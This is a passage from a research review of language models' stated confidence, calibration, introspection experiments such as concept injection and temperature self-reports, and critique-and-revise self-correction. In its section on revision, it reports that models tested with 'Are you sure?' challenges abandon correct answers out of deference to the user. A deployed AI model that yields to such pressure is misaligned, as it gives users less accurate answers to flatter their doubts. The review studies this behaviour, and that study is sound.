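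For the four models that did not reason before answering, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

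This weakens the case for reading the extra 38% as an assessment of quality. Much of it may be the model's readiness to stand by an answer, whatever that readiness comes from. The comparison is not exact, because these four models chose from listed options, while Gemma 3 wrote its own trivia answers. (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study, examines how confidence affects the decision to abstain.)

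The experiments on Gemma 3 also cover a narrow range of conditions. The answers were short, the main prompts forbade reasoning, and all the models were open, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Kumaran and colleagues found broadly similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But steering had a weaker effect in Qwen, and noising the line break had no effect in Magistral, where information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning. The researchers did not test small changes in prompt wording. They disclose that they all work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

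### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why stated confidence differs so much from accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers, then fitted a linear formula to predict that accuracy from the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. A second formula did the same for stated confidence, using a prompt that told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem but not to solve it. On new questions, the formulas explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence for Qwen.

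Each formula defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen, the similarity between the two formulas' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations in the direction of higher stated confidence would hardly change the predicted accuracy. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that it does not express in its stated confidence.

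Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result shows that the formulas share little but doesn't show that the network keeps the signals separate. The similarity also depends on the method. When the researchers instead compared average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached +0.26 for a model that only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem.

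They call this drop "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. The prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that the request to do both tasks caused the drop, not the reasoning.

None of these prompts had the model rate an answer it had already written, so the results do not contradict those for Gemma. A model that has not answered yet has no answer to draw information from. Its rating is closer to P(IK), its estimate of whether it will get a question right, than to P(True).

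Miao and Ungar also used their formula to correct the ratings. They predicted the model's accuracy on each question from its activations, then steered its stated confidence towards that prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral's calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The activations evidently contained useful information, but Miao and Ungar needed a separate formula, fitted to marked answers, to extract it.

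### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that produce high confidence ratings after wrong answers. They had Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions, then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that was identical except that it contained the correct answer. To measure how strongly the network favoured a high rating, they took the average logit for six high numbers and subtracted the average for six low ones.

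Zhao and colleagues traced the circuit that raises confidence ratings using only cases where the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own mistake. In Qwen, removing about 3,000 of the 527,743 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the bias towards high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. They conclude that a compact circuit raises confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is right.

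Changing ten components improved calibration on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts. Steering them reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing their activations with an average reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. However, a model that got one question in five right and stated 20% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's figures therefore do not show that its corrected confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

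Cacioli interprets these findings, together with those on Gemma and on separate directions, as a readout failure, in which the network contains information about correctness that its output does not express. A network could evaluate an answer just after reading it, and later layers could then raise the stated confidence. None of these studies traced both steps in the same model, and the circuit was found in much smaller models than Gemma, using cases chosen for their overconfidence. If stated confidence mostly tracks readiness to commit to an answer, removing that increase would lower the numbers without making them a better guide to which answers are right.

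## Whether models have access to themselves that outsiders lack

If another model rated the same answers as well as Gemma did, Gemma's confidence ratings would be judgements of how hard the question is or how plausible the answer looks. Suppose a model says it is 30% sure what year a small town opened its library. Anyone could guess that such dates are hard to get right, so the figure is self-knowledge only if it reflects something about this particular model, such as whether its training text included the town's history.

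Earlier tests found little evidence that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In the P(IK) experiment, each of the two models had only a small advantage on the questions that it alone got right. Models asked about their preferred words and sentences described nearly identical models as accurately as they described themselves. Other researchers have looked for self-knowledge in models' reports about their settings, their future behaviour and changes to their activations.

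### Two definitions of introspection

Shanahan objects to saying that models "know" things but is more willing to say that they introspect. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. Their main example is the model's temperature setting.

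When asked to estimate its temperature, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 usually answered that it didn't have one. It was then asked to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "HIGH".

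The network never receives the temperature as an input, but the temperature affects which words the program draws, and the model then bases its answer on those words. Comșa and Shanahan consider a correct answer about the temperature a minimal case of introspection because of this causal chain. They don't consider Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem introspection. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and it was probably imitating what human writers say.

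By the same definition, a model could introspect on its uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question, measuring how similar they are and reporting the result.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and a causal chain links the fever to the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Hunger is different, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, because people can tell they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

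Song and colleagues define introspection as requiring privileged access. It must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because someone with a copy of the network and unlimited computing power could work out anything about it.

In a hypothetical test, a model judges the sampling temperature of 100 of its own sentences and gets 80 right. Comșa and Shanahan would count the 80 correct reports as introspective, but Song and colleagues would count none of them if a second model also gets 80 right after reading the same sentences. If the second model gets only 65 right and would need much more computation to do better, the first model has privileged access.

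Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. When the researchers compared models' judgements of their own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences, neither were better than guessing.

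This result also counts against Comșa and Shanahan's example, since their definition requires accuracy. It is a weaker test of privileged access, because each model judged itself at the temperature under test, while the outside judges ran at a temperature of 0. A very high temperature could garble the self-judgement as well as the sentence. But when the models judged their own sentences at a temperature of 0, they did no better than on other models' sentences.

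The test also has some bearing on token probabilities, because a model that could tell its own words were improbable would have good evidence of a high temperature. The models that judged themselves had just written the sentence, so they had access to any trace of those probabilities in the cache, but this did not help them judge the temperature.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), who asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence about Mount Fuji and have to name the second character of the continuation it would write. Models also had to predict whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They had to answer these questions without written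 reasoning.

Without extra training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on unfamiliar sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained other models on the same facts. If the facts were all that mattered, a capable outsider should predict a model about as well as the model predicts itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. More training examples did not close this gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-3.5's advantage over an outsider was only 0.8 percentage points.

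Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. The retrained model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised a description of itself.

The researchers tested whether a model's predictions about its own answers matched the frequencies of those answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so an accurate model would answer "a" 70% of the time when asked for the second letter of its reply. On one such task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so Llama had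 not learned the frequencies from them.

Llama didn't need to represent the 70% figure to match it, however. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its reply internally and then works out the second letter. If it draws on the same distribution each time, it will answer "a" about 70% of the time, but stating that percentage is a different task. They also speculate that a model could convert the logprobs of its answer into words such as "I'm 80% confident", though the later experiments on Gemma make this unlikely to fully explain stated confidence.

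However, GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and Binder and colleagues did not test a model very similar to Llama, which might have predicted Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama did. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better because they can use their own learned concepts, but he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

The advantage was also limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they can't simulate a long text internally. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% accuracy against 74.5%).

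### Injecting a concept

Comparisons between models cannot show which internal state a report depends on. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore changed the states directly, using a form of activation steering he calls concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words.

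He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a pattern to the activations, starting just before the question. The prompt was the same on every trial, so nobody could tell from it alone whether an injection had occurred.

A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported the injection before naming the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect one.

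Injections might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and injections did not produce more yes answers. A model steered towards "bread" might also claim to detect a thought because doing so would let it talk about bread. In another version, he therefore told the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

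Lindsey warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in the successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 often added that a thought felt intense or out of place, and it may have made up such details.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald, who also worked on the temperature study, repeated the experiment with two large open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the layers they tested, as a share of coherent replies.

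| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |

The models detected injections far more often than they identified them. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things.

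Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Lederman and Mahowald also made the injected word visible by replacing the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with, for example, "Bread". This raised the rate at which Qwen correctly identified the word by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on partly separate processes. Psychologists have described something similar in people, who may notice that their mental processing is unusual and then invent an explanation.

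Their controls also weaken the detection results. At many layers, injections made Qwen just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer without this problem, steering led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so it does have some sensitivity to them, but part of the raw detection rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

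### What the input already reveals

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests for access to internal states, but they question whether several other experiments in which models seemed to succeed also test for it. In one earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups based on a model's activations, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

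The sentences described actions that were either acceptable or wrong, and some of the labels followed that distinction, so a model could do well by noticing what the sentences were about. When Singh and colleagues replaced those labels with ones that reflected the activations but were unrelated to the meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model.

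In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. The labels came from the strength of each answer inside the network. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the words "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network. The table shows the percentage of labels that the models and the classifier each got right.

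| | Llama 3 70B, known fact | Llama 3 70B, false claim | Gemma 3 27B, known fact | Gemma 3 27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier that saw two words | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known places more reliably. Likewise, a model that reports 95% confidence for France and 40% for an obscure island may be using only the familiarity of the names, which anyone can judge. The comparison shows that the input was sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't show that the models relied on the input, because the classifier probably learned from more examples than the 30 in the models' prompts.

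To find out what models detect in an injection, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight". They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it, but they leave its activations unchanged. If a model detects injections in particular, it should not report one in this condition.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with a fair number of correct detections and few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. This could have been because the prompt offered no better option, so the researchers let the models choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text and no intervention. Llama then did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed this version too. The models' reports seem to depend on whether something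 is odd rather than on whether someone has changed their activations.

The researchers argue that introspection requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection. A network uses its activations for every task, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The researchers imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate, and no outsider who saw only the text could match its accuracy, but it would not represent anything as a state of its own.

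Singh and colleagues could not run the gaslight test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't change those models' activations.

### How the network produces the report

If detection is only a rule of this kind, the network's internal workings should show it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of components. By default, "gate" components in the later layers promote the answer "No". "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other components in later layers.

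The researchers also tested whether Gemma detects some concepts only because their patterns push it towards saying yes. They compared concepts that Gemma often detected with ones it usually missed, and found the direction in which the two groups differed most. Giving the detected concepts the other group's values along that direction lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their original values along that direction and swapping everything else lowered the rate to 44.4%, a drop that a single "yes" direction would not explain.

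The ability to detect injections depends on post-training. Without post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Training on the better replies alone did not have this effect.

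Post-training makes some of these reports possible but also suppresses others. When the researchers removed the pattern behind Gemma's refusals from its activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts, which may explain why Gemma often answered "no" even when its network had registered the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of the same mismatch in Qwen and Llama. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, even when the model answered "no".

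This work counters the suspicion that injections merely bias models towards "yes". It doesn't counter Singh and colleagues' argument, because components that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off a default "No" are roughly what one would expect in an anomaly detector. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

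In a harder version of the task, Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Averaged across six ways of labelling the positions, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters located 44% to 66% of the injections. Choosing among the ten positions at random would locate 10%. The researchers had kept only the concepts that the models located best in preliminary trials. A small group of attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier positions, influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported.

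Locating an injection may be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences in the prompt and trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations at the end. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model itself 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the model had reached 89.6%. Even before the network was trained, when its parameters were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time.

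A disturbance therefore leaves an easily read trace in the later activations, even if the network has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can report the location of a disturbance without having wider access to its own computation. The fully pretrained model's accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up, and was only 37.7% when the researchers disturbed the activations a few layers later.

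Other models fail to report changes that a classifier can find. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. Classifiers that he trained on the activations of two models detected the changes with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A model that he trained to report such changes made no mistakes in 200 trials. The models that Lederman and Mahowald tested were far larger and did detect injections, so Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on such changes is too broad.

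### Injected concepts and output probabilities

The injection studies, like the earlier test of Qwen's cache, show that an internal change can affect a model's report without first appearing in the text, but they do not show that token probabilities can affect reports in this way.

An injection is a large disturbance that training did not prepare the network for. Probabilities of 0.44 for one word and 0.33 for another are ordinary, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not respond to them. To report the 0.44, the model would also have to identify a quantity, and the injection studies found that models are much worse at identifying what changed than at detecting that something changed.

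In one of Lindsey's failed trials, he injected the concept "ocean". The model denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had evidently made words about the ocean more likely, but the model's self-report did not reflect this.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on output probabilities. He showed models a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. To give this answer reliably, a model has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely it would have been to write the word itself.

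Opus 4.1 could disown the prefilled word "bread" by rereading the conversation and judging that the word doesn't fit, as any outsider could. Lindsey therefore injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, did not have the same effect. The text was the same in every case, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations when judging whether the word was its own.

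This is the best evidence that a model's cache can inform its judgement of what it was likely to say, but it concerns a yes-or-no answer about a word that was wildly out of place. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism could distinguish a word with a probability of 0.3 from one with 0.6, or that the model could estimate either probability. The injected pattern also came from activations recorded when a model was about to discuss bread, so it may represent a topic or an intention to discuss it, not a probability.

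Ferrara found that Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer when asked whether its computation had been changed, but was less confident in that answer when a change had been made. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. A model's stated confidence can therefore carry information about an internal change that its answer does not. But the change may have made the model less certain of everything, in which case the lower confidence was a side effect rather than a report of the change.

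Researchers still have to connect models' reports of planted signals with their reports of naturally occurring ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that some of the attention heads involved in reporting anomalies also help a model report naturally occurring signals. The paper takes no position on whether pretrained models have privileged access, but proposes testing this by training a different model to predict the first model's reports.

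To test whether a model has privileged access to its token probabilities, a researcher could change how likely it was to write a certain word while keeping the text fixed, then ask it how likely the word had been. The model would have such access if its answers followed the change and a nearly identical model, given the same text and the same training, could not match them.

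## Whether self-reflection improves what a model does

A model's assessment of its own answers could be useful even if an outsider could make the same assessment. If the assessment helps identify wrong answers, the model should do better by using it to correct or withhold them.

### The critique-and-revise loop

Two methods from 2023 shaped later work on self-correction. In one of them, Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it using only its own comments as feedback. The cycle can repeat.

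Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, adds a test and a memory. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, describes a loop of this kind:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator compares the result with the correct answer and reports success or failure.
3. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong.
4. The program adds the note to a memory.
5. The model tries again with the notes in its prompt.

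The second step uses outside feedback. In programming, this can come from running the code, but for an exam question someone has to supply the answer key.

Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to fix it. Zhou ran this loop with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that require combining facts from several articles, and made the model pick one of five error types in each note. In the first round, 96 of the 100 diagnoses blamed formatting. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the model wrote its notes freely. (The difference could be chance, with p = 0.059, and some of the diagnoses may have been right, because Zhou's program could reject an answer over its surface form.)

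### Revising without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the reported success of self-correction depended on outside feedback. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program stopped as soon as the answer was right, as in some earlier studies. In the other, the model had to decide by itself whether to keep its answer.

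The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K contains school math problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
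| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell on every test. Some drops are too small to mean much, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA. But Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, and other review prompts did not reverse the pattern.

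The answer key helps because the program stops at the first right answer, so the model can't replace it with a wrong one. Accuracy therefore can't fall, even if the model learns nothing from its reviews. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so someone who guessed at random from the remaining options after each wrong answer, up to twice, would fix half of the errors on average (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached, and GPT-4's to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

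Without this protection, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, although it kept its original answer 74.7% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". The prompt may also have contributed, because asking a model to review an answer can suggest that something is wrong with it. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant enough to lead a model to choose one when it is looking for a different answer.

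Huang and colleagues found another problem in the evidence for Self-Refine. Madaan and colleagues had reported that it raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on CommonGen-Hard, which tests writing under set constraints. But the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

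They also compared majority voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. A vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%, while a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%. They did not directly compare voting with one model revising its own work, which is different from debate. Still, a vote among only three answers reached 82.5%, while two rounds of self-revision took five calls to a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 and slightly lowered its accuracy.

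### When revision pays

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 30% of the 20 wrong ones and changes 10% of the 80 right ones to wrong ones. It gains six correct answers and loses eight, so its score falls to 78, even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. If it had started with 40 right answers, it would have gained 18 and lost four at the same rates, and its score would have risen to 54.

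In general, if *a* is the initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - as$$

Revision therefore improves accuracy only if *f*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). This threshold is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so the more accurate a model is, the better it must be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones when it revises.

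In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, yet every model became less accurate. GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy and changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. These rates imply that, per 100 questions, it lost about 9.2 right answers and fixed at most 3.5 wrong ones. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4 was nearly three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it would have had to be at least 7.6 times as likely to break even, because it started with 7.6 right answers for every wrong one.

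A model can thus have some information about its errors and still do worse by acting on it. The models lost an average of 8.1 points when challenged with "Are you sure?" and 22.9 when challenged with "I don't think so, are you sure?", so part of the loss came from deference to the user.

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, tried to remove such hints. They sampled four answers to each question from GPT-3.5, had it criticise each one separately, then gave it all the answers and criticisms and asked for a final answer. They also ran a version without the criticisms, to separate their effect from that of seeing several answers.

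On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, a measure of similarity to reference answers rose from 66.8 for a single answer to 72.8 with reflection. Without the criticisms it was 60.7. On HotpotQA, reflection lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%, while the version without criticisms scored 80.8%. (Li and colleagues graded these answers by hand. When answers had to match exactly, as in Huang's test, reflection lowered the score from 50.5% to 37.0%.)

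Li and colleagues ran a further experiment on HotpotQA that helps explain the difference. They gave the model ten candidate answers per question, including deliberately bad ones, to vary how many were right. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. It also made the model less likely to follow the majority of the candidates, which hurts accuracy when most of them are right. They suggest reflecting only when sampled answers disagree, especially on difficult questions. They guess that reflection helped on TruthfulQA because more of the first answers were bad.

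### Checking inside the working-out

The models in these studies were asked to review their answers after giving them. Reasoning models often check their work without being asked, because reinforcement learning has rewarded long reasoning that ends in correct answers. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a model calculates the weight of part of a molecule as 31, writes "Wait", and recalculates it as 45.

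When models recheck their work, they usually change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that about 85% to 95% of rechecks confirm the earlier step and leave the intermediate results and final answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching a candidate answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones, where reflection would be more useful.

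Checking can still be useful despite these figures. If a piece of reasoning contains 20 rechecks (a hypothetical number) and 10% of them correct something, one of those two corrections could decide the answer. A check that confirms a correct step also gives the right result, though it uses computation. A reward that depends only on the final answer does little to discourage such checks.

The timing of a check seems to matter more than the number of checks. *ReasoningFlow* looked at checks of individual steps that led to an explicit correction, and found that 64% of the steps were correct before correction and 84% after. Corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). Many such corrections can occur before the first candidate answer, so *First Try Matters* would not count them as reflections.

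*FoE* (2026) supports the same reading. When reasoning models kept writing solutions after their first, they reflected less often, less completely and less deeply. The paper describes the share of errors that reflection corrected as extremely limited, and distinguishes real corrections from "fake" ones and from refusals to correct. It recommends encouraging reflection within the first solution.

Adding a separate checking stage has had little success on hard problems. *ReFlect* (2026) tested nine ways of checking answers to 300 problems, including verbal review, running code and asking another model. All had false-positive rates of 76% to 98%, where a false positive is a wrong answer marked as correct. These rates may be unreliable, because one of the nine checks had access to the right answers and should have had no false positives. Attempts to repair answers succeeded only 5% to 16% of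 the time, whatever form the feedback took. The paper concludes that a 70-billion-parameter model often can't find the right answer even when told what is wrong.

Results are more favourable for latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in their internal activations without writing out the steps. Researchers can still read off the most probable answer at each step. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), 32% of runs settled on one answer and then switched to another, and accuracy was 34% higher in these runs than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, which suggests that it was moving away from a superficial match. Only 52% of switches ended on the right answer. Comparing runs with and without a switch can't establish the paper's claim that revising makes the model more accurate,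 because the two groups may contain different kinds of question.

### Deciding whether to answer

A model that can't fix its errors could still avoid some of them by declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Kumaran and four colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, tests whether models use confidence to decide when to decline. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters) and Qwen (80 billion) 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They also tested a Llama model but left it out because it declined only 4% of the time.

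In the first phase, each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then showed the model its answer in a new prompt and asked for a confidence rating. They took both measurements before the model could abstain.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. To encourage caution, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

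That is a small gain for withholding more than half of the answers. Assuming GPT-4o would have given the same answers as before, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. Still, token probability from the first phase predicted whether it would answer far better than the question's general difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when this probability was about 77%.

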